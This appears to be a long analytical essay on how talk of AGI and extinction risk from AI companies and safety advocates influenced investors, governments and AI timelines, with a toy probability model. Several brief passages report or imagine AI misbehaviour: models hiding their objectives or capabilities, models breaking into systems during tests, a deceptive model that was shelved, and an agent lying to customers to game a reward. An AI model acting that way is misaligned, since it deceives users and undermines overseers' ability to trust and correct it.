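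Most sellers of expert systems promised the skills of one kind of specialist, such as a doctor or a geologist, instead of a machine that could do everything. Each new rule could conflict with old ones, so the programs became harder to maintain as they grew. The market for the specialized computers that ran them collapsed in 1987. Today's companies can point to models that have kept improving as they got larger, so their claims are more believable and have lasted longer. However, neither boom is a precedent for today's warnings that AI might exterminate people. The Navy, for example, gave reporters no such warning about the perceptron.

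### Can a company profit from talk of extinction?

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims and adds a warning. Someone who complains that an app controls its users' minds also tells advertisers that it works. Vinsel was mainly writing about outside critics, but a chief executive who warns about his own product can make both the inflated claim and the criticism himself.

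The AI Now Institute, a research group that opposes the concentration of power in large technology companies, called AGI "the argument to end all arguments" in *Artificial Power* (2025), because objections to a data centre's electricity use seem petty if AGI will soon solve climate change. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticised the open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause in AI training. They thought it drew attention away from existing harms and towards speculative ones, and so helped the companies it was supposed to restrain. Two months later, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

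These critics are right that warnings of extinction can help a company. They make its product seem powerful, and they may distract legislators from issues such as copyright. But if this were the main reason for the warnings, one would expect every company that promotes AGI to give them. Meta, Amazon, Alibaba and DeepSeek have hardly mentioned extinction, although they also want investors, staff and lenient regulators. The executives who have talked about it most had read the safety community's work or knew its members. Commercial motives can explain why so many companies talk about AGI, but not why only some of them talk about extinction.

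A critic could answer that a selling point works best when competitors don't share it. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential as in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, and notes that the company courts business customers by emphasising safety. This may well be true of Anthropic, but it explains less about OpenAI, which said more about extinction in 2023 than it does now, even though it now has far more to sell.

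### What the warnings cost

The State of AI argues that for five years Anthropic could talk about existential risk with unusually little downside. By the autumn of 2026 that was no longer true. In an AP-NORC poll published that October, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Although company leaders were not the only people giving this warning, and Americans also dislike AI for more ordinary reasons, such as data centres near their homes, a business that wanted to be popular would not have chosen this message.

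The warnings also led to a lawsuit. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that this was an illegal agreement between competitors, which would make their subscriptions worth less. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself. The plaintiffs' side used the warning too, as their lead lawyer said that AI "could kill us all" if the companies were left to agree on safety among themselves.

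Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for conversations about safety. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

Companies could have a selfish motive even for supporting a joint slowdown. If every leading company slowed down, each could spend less on computers without losing customers to the others, as in a cartel. Anthropic's unwillingness to slow down alone is consistent with this motive, but also with the belief that a careful company that falls behind protects nobody. President Trump, by contrast, asked why the industry's leaders wanted regulation that, if strong enough, would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

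Caution has also delayed products. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The delay was short, since a successor came out in mid-November. Any company might hold back a model that deceives its users, whether or not it believed AI could cause human extinction. Still, OpenAI gave up sales because of tests that its competitors could have ignored.

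### What Anthropic told its shareholders

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors. American law makes a company liable if its prospectus contains false statements or leaves out important facts. The law also protects many corporate forecasts from lawsuits, but not those made in an initial public offering. Anthropic therefore had to be more careful in this document than Amodei has to be in an essay.

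Ortutay counted 93 pages of risks out of 335, compared with 38 for SpaceX. Mills puts the length at 69,800 words, more than four times Meta's. Anthropic warned that advanced AI without enough safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also disclosed that its models had become better at concealing their objectives, and that four of them had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. Nolan quotes a warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

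The warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing do not prove that its leaders believe what they say about extinction. Shareholders sue companies for leaving out risks, and rarely for warning them too much. Amodei had publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, so the lawyers could hardly leave that risk out. The law also focuses the filing on risks to investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that it contains little about the risks to everyone else. For example, Anthropic wrote that AI might advance faster than anyone could make it safe, and that this could adversely affect its business.

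The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who fears extinction from AI, thought the prospectus downplayed the danger. He found only brief mentions of existential risk, and thought Anthropic wanted to sound like as normal a company as possible. Journalists who called the warnings extraordinary were comparing them with other companies' prospectuses, and he was comparing them with what Anthropic usually says, so both can be right. If Anthropic talked about extinction mainly to excite investors, we would expect the prospectus to say more about it.

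Anthropic was bolder about AI's progress. In Mowshowitz's reading, its core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. I. J. Good described this idea in 1965. Anthropic put it in a document that investors can sue over, which suggests that its leaders believe at least this part of the AGI narrative, or are confident enough to risk a lawsuit over it.

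Shareholders will have little power to make Anthropic's founders choose between safety and profit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders keep 50.1% of the ordinary votes, and a trust with no financial interest in the company can elect most of the board. The newsletter *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that in June Anthropic published a case for pausing AI three days after submitting its first draft of the prospectus. The founders could pause without asking shareholders, although Mowshowitz reports that they do not intend to slow down alone. The share price could still put pressure on them, because Anthropic will need more money and pays its staff partly in shares.

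Investors bought about $81 billion of Anthropic shares in November, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). Fear of human extinction from AI gives investors no reason to buy different shares, because extinction would wipe out those investments too. Smaller risks should lower the share price, such as an accident that ruins Anthropic but leaves its competitors in business.

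## How company leaders carry the message to governments

Governments can give AI companies things that investors can't, such as power lines, export rules and protection from state laws. Company leaders were talking to officials about AGI well before ChatGPT, and many of these conversations are on record. It is harder to find out whether these conversations convinced officials, and harder still to show that they led a government to do something it would not have done anyway.

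### The warning that reached Obama

Musk wrote in 2023 that he met privately with President Obama only once, and that he used the meeting "to encourage AI regulation" rather than to promote Tesla or SpaceX. Fortune (2023) notes that the two had dinner in San Francisco in February 2015, which may be the meeting he meant. He gave a similar account at the 2026 trial, where, according to Axios, he testified that he had talked to "anyone and everyone" about AI safety and remembered his brother calling it a buzzkill.

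OpenAI did not exist yet, and Musk had recommended Bostrom's book six months earlier, so the warning that reached the US president was largely the safety community's.

In a 2016 interview with *Wired*, quoted in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), Obama mentioned having spoken to people like Musk and saw "some prudence" in watching for signs of general intelligence. But he thought it might be three to five decades away, if it ever came, and that a later generation could deal with it. He wanted his national security team to worry about hackers and told them "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world", according to ETCentric's *President Obama and MIT Media Lab Director Talk Future of AI*.

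The advocates also wrote to the Obama administration directly. When the White House asked the public for advice on AI in June 2016, the 161 responses included some from MIRI, Bostrom's institute and OpenAI. That October, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) judged it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's broad intelligence within 20 years, and said that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It cited a consensus among private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away.

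MIRI called the result "very promising" because the officials also recommended some research on long-term risks. But the White House had sided with most AI researchers on how soon to worry. The researchers' main American society had told the White House that they were sceptical of the superintelligence Bostrom described. This case is reassuring for anyone who fears attention hazards, because the advocates reached the president and his government neither regulated AGI nor tried to build it.

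Musk warned the state governors about AI in July 2017. *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'* (Morris, 2017) reports that he called for swift government intervention and cited his own access to the technology as a credential: "I have access to the very most cutting edge AI." He was a co-chairman of OpenAI by then, so he could speak as an insider, but the governors don't seem to have acted on his warning.

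### Altman and the Chinese "Manhattan Project"

According to an April 2026 investigation in *The New Yorker* by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, Altman repeatedly told US intelligence officials, beginning in 2017, that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up (summarised in Landymore, *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*). When officials asked for his source, he replied, "I've heard things." One official looked into the claim, found nothing to support it and concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

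China's government published a plan in July 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. Altman may have been exaggerating that plan, which did not describe a crash programme to build AGI.

The billions didn't come. One sceptical official doesn't represent a whole government, and other officials may have remembered the claim after forgetting who made it. Still, this is a reason to doubt that governments simply believe what AI companies tell them.

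Brockman reportedly had a more ambitious idea, which OpenAI's staff called the "countries plan". Rival governments, including China's and Russia's, would compete for OpenAI's technology, possibly by outbidding each other. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described it as a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation has to fund the company because refusing would be dangerous. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*, OpenAI calls this account "ridiculous" and says people only discussed, at a high level, how to encourage nations to cooperate. *The New Yorker*, which reviewed documents from the time, reports that executives liked the plan and dropped it only after employees talked about quitting.

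Clark now works for Anthropic, a competitor, but other people also witnessed the episode. If the account is right, it was a small attention hazard. Page Hedley, an ethics and policy adviser, had been presenting ways to avoid a nuclear-style arms race. He understood Brockman's reasoning to be, "It worked for nuclear weapons, why not AI?" Some of the employees who objected were also worried about safety, so safety concerns may have both prompted the plan and stopped it.

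### After ChatGPT

On 16 May 2023, Altman testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee and proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted Altman's 2015 statement that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have had the effect on jobs in mind. Altman replied about jobs. He said "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong" only after another witness, Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* replays that answer.

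Senator Blumenthal had the safety community's central claim in front of him, in the words of OpenAI's chief executive, and took it for a remark about unemployment. Karnofsky had worried that officials would understand how powerful AI could be but miss the danger. Blumenthal seems to have seen a danger, but it was job loss, which he already understood.

Amodei testified to the same subcommittee that July, alongside Bengio. He focused on biology and warned that within two or three years AI might supply the missing steps that most people would need to make biological weapons. He asked for secure chip supply chains and a testing regime for new models. Senators could understand this threat without believing in AGI, since it required only that a malicious person use a somewhat better chatbot.

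Neither man got what he asked for from Congress, which created no licensing agency and no compulsory tests. That October, Biden signed an executive order that made developers of the largest AI models report their safety tests to the government. Altman often visited the Biden White House, according to Marantz, and several of its national security officials told Marantz they recalled Altman saying the order did not go far enough.

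Britain acted faster. On 24 May 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and his office listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. Two weeks later he announced the first international summit on AI safety. This is the best-documented case of a government acting soon after company leaders talked to it about extinction. But in those two weeks the three men and hundreds of other scientists and executives also signed the statement on extinction, so the meeting may only have confirmed what Sunak was hearing from others.

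### Two letters to the Trump administration

A few days before Trump's second inauguration, Altman spoke to him by phone for 25 minutes. The Japan Times (2025) reports that Altman told him the industry would achieve AGI during his term. Altman added that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had completed a $100 billion deal to build data centres in order to get there before China. Trump announced the project at the White House the day after he took office. An investment of $100 billion would probably have appealed to Trump even if Altman hadn't mentioned AGI.

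The administration then asked for advice on a national AI Action Plan. Anthropic (2025) replied on 6 March. OpenAI replied a week later in a letter from Lehane (2025), its head of global affairs. The two can be compared point by point:

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Safety advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | "Powerful AI" as soon as late 2026 or 2027 | The industry "approaches" AGI; no date | Many gave similar dates |
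| China | An adversary to keep behind | Determined to overtake America by 2030 | Many feared a race, though some backed chip controls |
| Extinction | No mention | No mention | Their main concern |
| Power | 50 more gigawatts for AI by 2027 | New transmission lines and pipelines, faster permits | Not one of their aims |
| Chips | Tighter controls, including on the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China | Strict controls on China, no caps on sales to friendly countries | Closer to Anthropic |
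| Testing | Keep the government's AI Safety Institute; require tests if evidence shows critical risks | Voluntary, with relief from state laws in return | Many wanted compulsory tests |

Anthropic came closest to the community's main fear in its list of security measures, where it asked for a study of what might be necessary to ensure "sufficient control over and security of highly agentic models", meaning models that act by themselves. It wrote much more about biological weapons. It reported that its newest model had become better at some of the work of making them, and that DeepSeek's R1 had answered most of Anthropic's questions about them, even when the malicious intent was obvious.

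OpenAI cited China to support nearly everything it wanted. Lehane argued that the 781 AI bills then before state legislatures would burden American companies more than Chinese ones. He also argued that if Chinese companies could train on copyrighted work and American companies could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". He cited SB 1047, a California bill that safety advocates had helped to write and the governor had already vetoed, as an example of a state rule that companies should be able to escape.

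The audience may explain why neither company mentioned extinction. The government had asked for ways to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance", and Lehane opened his letter by quoting Trump on global dominance. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, also began its submission by describing the breakneck pace of progress and AI's "vast potential". If everyone who writes to the White House adopts its vocabulary, the government also influences what the companies say.

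The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) disputes the claim about China as well. The article reproduces part of an OpenAI letter to the White House science office and argues that the story of a race to AGI is powerful but misleading because China's AI strategy puts longer-term development goals first.

The companies' letters were two among many. NITRD, the federal office that collected the responses, published 10,068 of them, and Just Security lists newspaper publishers, business groups and civil-liberties organisations among the authors. The administration's later decisions fit the two letters unevenly:

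- **Power.** The Action Plan of July 2025 promised faster permits for data centres and power lines. Both companies had asked for this, but Anthropic's letter had already praised Trump for making energy a priority on his first day.
- **Chips.** Both companies wanted to keep Biden's three-tier system for chip exports in some form, and the administration scrapped it in May. It restricted the H20 in April, as Anthropic wanted, and reversed itself in July after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied against the restriction.
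- **Testing.** The government kept the AI Safety Institute but took "safety" out of its name. Testing stayed voluntary.
- **State laws.** The Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI regulation. Trump later ordered his officials to challenge such laws in court.

The Action Plan discusses winning a race at length but doesn't discuss AGI. The administration seems to have accepted the companies' requests where it already agreed with them, and to have ignored the forecast that was meant to show the requests were urgent.

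Altman's own requests had changed by then. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that making companies get government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous", though he had proposed licensing to the Senate two years earlier. He also said that meeting demand for AI "requires more chips, training data, energy, and supercomputers", and that "infrastructure is destiny". Fortune (2025) found the senators more deferential to him than they had been to other technology executives.

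### People who changed jobs

On 2 December 2025, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, testified about China to a Senate subcommittee. He predicted in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025) that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration". He called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the most important factor the United States could control. The best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's, and factories were producing perhaps a hundred times as many of them.

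His main evidence that the threat was real was that in September a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI carrying out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. He also complained that Chinese laboratories rarely publish tests for misalignment, which made one of the safety community's concerns a reason for allies to buy American.

Chhabra warned against letting China buy Nvidia's H200, a far better chip than the H20. Six days later Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. Chhabra had access to the government, but his warning did not prevent the approval.

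Chhabra had worked on this subject for years. Before joining Biden's National Security Council, he was a fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank that began in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, who had once worked at Bostrom's institute, also went to the Biden White House, as did Ben Buchanan, who became Biden's adviser on AI. In September 2022 Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that America must maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Chhabra, who had worked for Sullivan, used the same phrase in his testimony for Anthropic. In this case the company seems to have taken part of its message from the government.

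The government's testing body had similar links. Paul Christiano became its head of AI safety in 2024, and its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, joined Anthropic the following year. These careers show how officials could have heard the safety community's arguments without hearing from a chief executive. They don't show that the arguments persuaded officials, since people also adopt their employers' priorities. Trump's appointees mostly came from elsewhere. David Sacks was a technology investor, and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, came from the AI company Scale.

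The proposal for an American Manhattan Project to build AGI owes more to someone from the safety community. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years, but it reached the mainstream in June 2024 with a manifesto by Leopold Aschenbrenner. He had worked on a safety team at OpenAI and, before that, at Bankman-Fried's charitable fund. That November, the congressional commission on China made such a project its top recommendation, although it had little evidence that China was racing to build AGI. Congress did not set up the project. The order of events suggests that the manifesto influenced the commission but doesn't prove it.

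### The accord of 2026

Good contacts did not protect Anthropic from the Trump administration. In February 2026, Trump barred federal agencies from using the company's products after it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. OpenAI quickly made its own deal with the Pentagon.

OpenAI's leaders were also trying to influence who made the laws. Fortune (2026) reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, was the biggest donor to Leading the Future. The group was campaigning against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had written New York's AI safety law. Officials would therefore have drawn different conclusions about OpenAI's views on safety from its essays than from Brockman's donations.

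By September, company leaders were contradicting one another at a meeting of G20 technology and commerce ministers. Altman said "people should run the future, not AI". Huang warned against messages of fear and said the worst outcome for a country would be to miss out on AI and be "left behind", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Huang sells chips to anyone building AI, so he would lose customers if the race slowed.

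Trump first responded to that autumn's warnings by calling fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a joint slowdown and his main rivals agreed (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, September 2026). But on 29 September he and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. On 4 October he announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, October 2026).

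Reuters reported the first deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Advocates had been asking for outside audits for years. The companies can still leave without breaking a law, so the accord is closer to the voluntary partnership in OpenAI's 2025 letter.

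Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence", a term associated with Bostrom. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name? Executive Order Directs Agencies To Say 'Super Intelligence'* (November 2026) that the administration uses the term for all AI and did not change the legal definition. The order is therefore poor evidence that anyone in the government expects machines to surpass people.

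Several things could have changed Trump's approach in those two weeks, including the companies' sudden agreement, polls showing that most Americans were worried, and the upcoming midterm elections. He did not change it much. In November he told Reuters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave America far behind China, and later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026).

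### What officials say persuaded them

Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, gave one of the few first-hand accounts of how Biden came to worry about AI. He told the Associated Press in October 2023 that Biden was impressed and alarmed after seeing fake AI images of himself and his dog, reading AI's bad poetry and hearing software clone a voice. Reed said a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI added to Biden's worries. Biden had also questioned company leaders and campaigners at several meetings, but Reed's examples were mostly things the president had seen or heard for himself.

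In 2016 officials heard about superintelligence from Musk, Bostrom, MIRI and OpenAI, and decided that it should hardly affect policy. In 2023, after ChatGPT had come out, many of the same people gave much the same warning, and governments held hearings and summits. The messengers had also become more impressive, since OpenAI was now famous and Hinton and Bengio had joined the advocates, but ChatGPT had helped to bring about both of those changes.

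A Chinese product may have drawn Trump's attention to AI, as ChatGPT drew Biden's. In January 2025 Trump called DeepSeek's new model a "wake-up call" for American industry. Both companies cited the model in their letters six weeks later to support their requests, but they hadn't needed to bring it to his attention.

Advocates who approached governments directly also had plenty of access. *Politico* reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding a programme that placed AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. It is hard to tell how much the fellows achieved, because the companies were asking for some of the same safety tests.

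The chip controls are harder to attribute to ChatGPT, because Biden's government imposed them in early October 2022, nearly eight weeks before ChatGPT came out. They were partly meant to slow China's progress in AI, and Chhabra and other former CSET staff were working at the White House at the time. If any major government decision before ChatGPT owed something to people with ties to the safety community, it is probably this one. But it also had other causes. Chhabra testified that the policy goes back to Trump's first term, when the government restricted exports to Huawei and to China's largest chip maker, and suspicion of China was reason enough for those restrictions.

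## How much would remain without the safety community

Nobody can rerun history without the safety community, so every estimate of how much it sped up AGI is a guess. Most of these guesses come from people in or near the community, who may overrate its importance even when they regret what it did.

Oliver Habryka, in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023), explained why his team, which also runs LessWrong, was closing an office in Berkeley for people who work on catastrophic risks. He was no longer sure that helping the community grow was good for the world. He thought its ideas had played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it had probably had a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines". He gave no number there, but other people have offered some in online discussions:

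| Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About 5 years in expectation | How much sooner AGI will come because of the community |
| Less than 4 years | The same, even if the community made serious work on AGI start 10 years early |
| 3% chance of more than 10 years | The same |
| 6 months to a year | How far behind AI would have been in 2025 without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or a direct replacement |
| 3 to 5 months | The effect of Anthropic alone, mostly because ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out sooner |

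"In expectation" means the average of the possible speed-ups, weighted by likelihood. One participant was surprised by a figure as low as five years because they had thought people believed it was 10 to 40.

### Why the estimates differ

People who favour low figures rely mainly on the falling price of computing. Gamers would have paid for better graphics chips anyway, so in a world without AGI companies, a hobbyist in 2023 could still have bought something like Nvidia's best gaming card. Each year more people could have afforded to train a fairly large network, and eventually one of them would have got a striking result and shown it to investors. The person who made this argument used to try out fringe AI ideas for fun, and expected that they would have been one of many who noticed.

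A late start would also have meant faster progress afterwards. Suppose, with invented dates, that serious work on AGI began in 2010 and takes 18 years, ending in 2028. If it had begun in 2020, researchers would have had much better chips from the start and might have needed only 11 years, finishing in 2031. Starting ten years later would then have delayed AGI by only three years. This holds if most progress comes from trying things that new hardware has just made possible. If progress depends on a long series of ideas, each building on the last, better chips save much less time. The history of scaling laws mostly supports the hardware view, because several groups found such laws once they could run the experiments.

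The estimates also depend on whether other people would have taken the founders' places. Sutskever, Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Hassabis would all have worked on AI even if LessWrong had never existed. On this view, the people Yudkowsky introduced would have found similar partners a little later without him. But Sutskever would probably have stayed at Google and LeCun was already at Facebook, and neither company was in a hurry to build a model like GPT-3.

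People who favour higher figures put more weight on what founders believe. Someone who expects AGI will spend millions of dollars training a general-purpose model when an ordinary manager would call the idea science fiction. Once the model works, other companies can copy it without embarrassment. Habryka also suspected that people who think about AGI all day are better at making progress towards it than the average AI researcher. He thought it less likely that the community just attracts clever people who are open to strange ideas and might have done well in AI anyway.

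Habryka also blamed the safety research in which Christiano, Amodei and others had trained programs on human preferences. OpenAI later used the method to turn models that only continued a text into assistants that followed instructions. Habryka guessed that this had removed an obstacle to selling AI, attracted a great deal of investment and perhaps started an arms race between Microsoft and Google. A company that wanted to sell a chatbot would eventually have looked for a method like this, but the safety community had already developed one.

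The individual cases suggest a total speedup of two to five years, rather than six months or a decade. Thiel's money probably brought DeepMind's research forward by two or three years, and OpenAI probably brought a model like GPT-3 forward by one to three. These gains overlap, because OpenAI's founders were partly reacting to DeepMind.

An earlier start could be an advantage. If the community made language models appear five years sooner but will make AGI arrive only one year sooner, researchers have gained four years to study systems that resemble AGI. OpenAI may have lengthened this period because it had much less money than DeepMind, which could have moved on to larger models faster if it had built the first GPT-3. The strength of this argument depends on how people used the extra time, which the safety community also influenced.

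### Manheim's quiet alternative

The AI-risk researcher David Manheim wrote an alternative history in which Yudkowsky never talked to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman. Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell never became worried, and nobody founded DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. AI still advances, but more slowly at first:

- **2021.** Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese laboratories have developed language models while working on translation. Cloud providers sell them as a dull text service, and few people think of them as intelligent.
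- **2023.** Businesses use the models for customer support and sales. Hobbyists discover that larger models trained on stolen data are much better, but they can't afford to go on. The big firms quietly take over the idea.
- **2025.** A telephone company rewards its AI agent for closing complaints quickly. The agent learns to tell customers that an engineer has already visited and found nothing wrong. After such accidents, companies buy better monitoring software and carry on.
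- **2026.** Scaling takes off. Models as big as GPT-4 cost a few million dollars to train instead of a hundred million or more.
- **2027–28.** Companies put billions into models for their own use, while outsiders think progress has stalled. The models hide some of what they can do, and nobody is looking for that. By 2028 AI has caught up with the fastest forecasts made in the real world, after "a slower ramp but a far more explosive ending".

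Manheim told the story to challenge the assumption that without the community, AI would have come later and people would have used the extra time to make it safe. In the story, AI does get a slower start, but hardly anybody spends the extra time on safety because nobody has told them there is a problem. He did not offer the story as evidence.

The companies in this story also have no AGI narrative. They fund their models from their own profits, hide the spending in internal budgets and never pitch a vision to investors or ministers. Governments regulate particular accidents and see no reason to race. Manheim's world has almost no attention hazard but may still end in disaster. This is a reason not to judge advocacy only by the attention it attracts.

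One critic replied that the idea of AI was already widespread, or "in the groundwater". Philosophy students learned about thinking machines in their first year, Deep Blue had made world news, robot takeovers were common in films, and Kurzweil and Moravec had published predicted dates for human-level AI. When neural networks improved, people would still have wanted to beat humans at Go and build better chatbots. This critic gave the estimate of six months to a year, and expected that the main difference without the safety community would be less attention to alignment and doom.

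Manheim thought this assumed that technology is predetermined. He doubted that Microsoft and Facebook would have concentrated on language models if they had led AI with the goals they had at the time. He pointed out that companies abandoned solar power during the 1970s and 1980s, although the technology existed. The comparison is only partly convincing. Solar power had to compete with cheap coal and oil, while language models compete with expensive office labor, so companies had a stronger reason to develop them. Facebook built language models before ChatGPT, including one in 2022 that matched GPT-3 in size. But it was following OpenAI by then, so this doesn't show what it would have done without OpenAI's example.

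Another reader suggested that people would have rediscovered the alignment problem when companion chatbots harmed their users. Manheim expected engineers to treat such cases as errors to patch. He noted that some clever people still deny that language models reason, although they have heard the arguments for years.

The late explosion in Manheim's story needs some extra luck. If a dollar buys twice as much computing every two years, a model that cost $100 million to train in 2022 would cost about $25 million in 2026. To bring the cost down to a few million, researchers would need much better methods, and they would probably find fewer of these in a world with less AI research. Manheim also supposes that other firms get access to the technology of ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. That would make chips more plentiful, but it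 has little to do with the safety community.

His story also removes more than the safety community. Hassabis wanted to build general AI before the Singularity Institute existed, and Hinton started to worry because of what GPT-4 could do. Without the safety community, narrowly defined, some people in AI would probably still have had a grand vision and some would have had serious fears, though they might have had less money and started later.

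### A small model of how a state notices

A simple calculation shows why losing a major cause can change an outcome less than one might expect. Suppose a state can notice AGI in three ways within some fixed period. The probabilities are invented:

- AI companies convince it, with probability 0.6.
- Its own agencies work it out, with probability 0.3.
- A striking product such as ChatGPT makes it obvious, with probability 0.5.

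The state misses AGI only if all three fail. If they are independent, meaning that the success of one doesn't change the chances of the others, the probability of noticing is

$$P = 1 - (1-c)(1-a)(1-p)$$

where $c$, $a$ and $p$ are the probabilities for companies, agencies and a product. The chances of failure are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.14. So the state notices with probability 0.86.

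Without the companies' message, the chance that neither the agencies nor a product alerts the state is 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35, so the state still notices with probability 0.65. The companies' message convinced the state 60% of the time, but removing it lowers the chance of noticing by only 21 percentage points, because in most of those cases something else would have alerted the state too.

But the safety community also helped produce ChatGPT, which grew out of GPT-3 and training on human preferences. If the chance of such a product in the same period falls to 0.2 without the community, the chance that the state fails to notice rises to 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56, leaving a 0.44 chance that it notices. Treating ChatGPT as a separate cause would therefore underestimate historical dependence on the community by half in this example.

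Removing the companies completely is too harsh, because somebody else would have started a few. If those companies were later or less persuasive and convinced the state with probability 0.3, the result would be 0.61. For advocacy that stops today, the calculation leaves the existing companies in place:

| Case | Companies | Agencies | Product | State notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As things are | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.86 |
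| No company message | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| No company message, product less likely | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.44 |
| Other companies, product less likely | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.61 |
| Advocacy stops today | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.83 |

If advocates fell silent now, the companies might lose some credibility and agencies might lose some well-informed staff, so both figures drop slightly. The companies would still have investors to persuade and competitors to beat, and the models would keep improving. The probability falls by 3 points, compared with 42 points in the harshest scenario for the past. The community may therefore have mattered a great deal to how states came to notice AGI, even if it has very little effect on whether they notice it from now on. For a state that has already seen a convincing product, $p$ is 1, so the probability is 1 whatever advocates do.

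The largest fault of this model is that it leaves out delay. Much of what looks like a difference in whether a state notices AGI is a difference in when it notices. Suppose the probabilities apply to a five-year period and stay the same in later periods. In the harshest case, the chance that a state misses AGI is 0.56 over the first five years, but over twenty years it falls to 0.56⁴, or about 0.10. The chance that the state notices therefore rises from 0.44 to 0.90.

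The three routes also affect one another. Zhu Song-Chun, a professor at Peking University, told a Chinese political conference in March 2023 that the country should commit fully to AGI. He had worked on general AI for years, but the release of ChatGPT about three months earlier probably made his audience more attentive. If agencies noticed AGI only after companies had convinced the state, the total would be 0.80 instead of 0.86, and removing the companies would lower it to 0.50.

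Finally, a state can notice AGI without racing to build it. Obama's officials read about superintelligence in 2016 and decided to leave it to a later generation. Advocates may also change how a state reacts once it notices, which this model can't measure.

### Is AGI in the water supply?

In July 2026 two people on LessWrong argued about whether the safety community still speeds up AI. One of them thought AGI was now "in the water supply". Before about 2020, few machine-learning researchers took AGI seriously. People worried about safety did a small share of all AI research, but they therefore did a much larger share of the research by people aiming at AGI, and they ended up helping to create the AI companies. Most leading laboratories now aim at AGI, so convincing one more person that it matters adds little.

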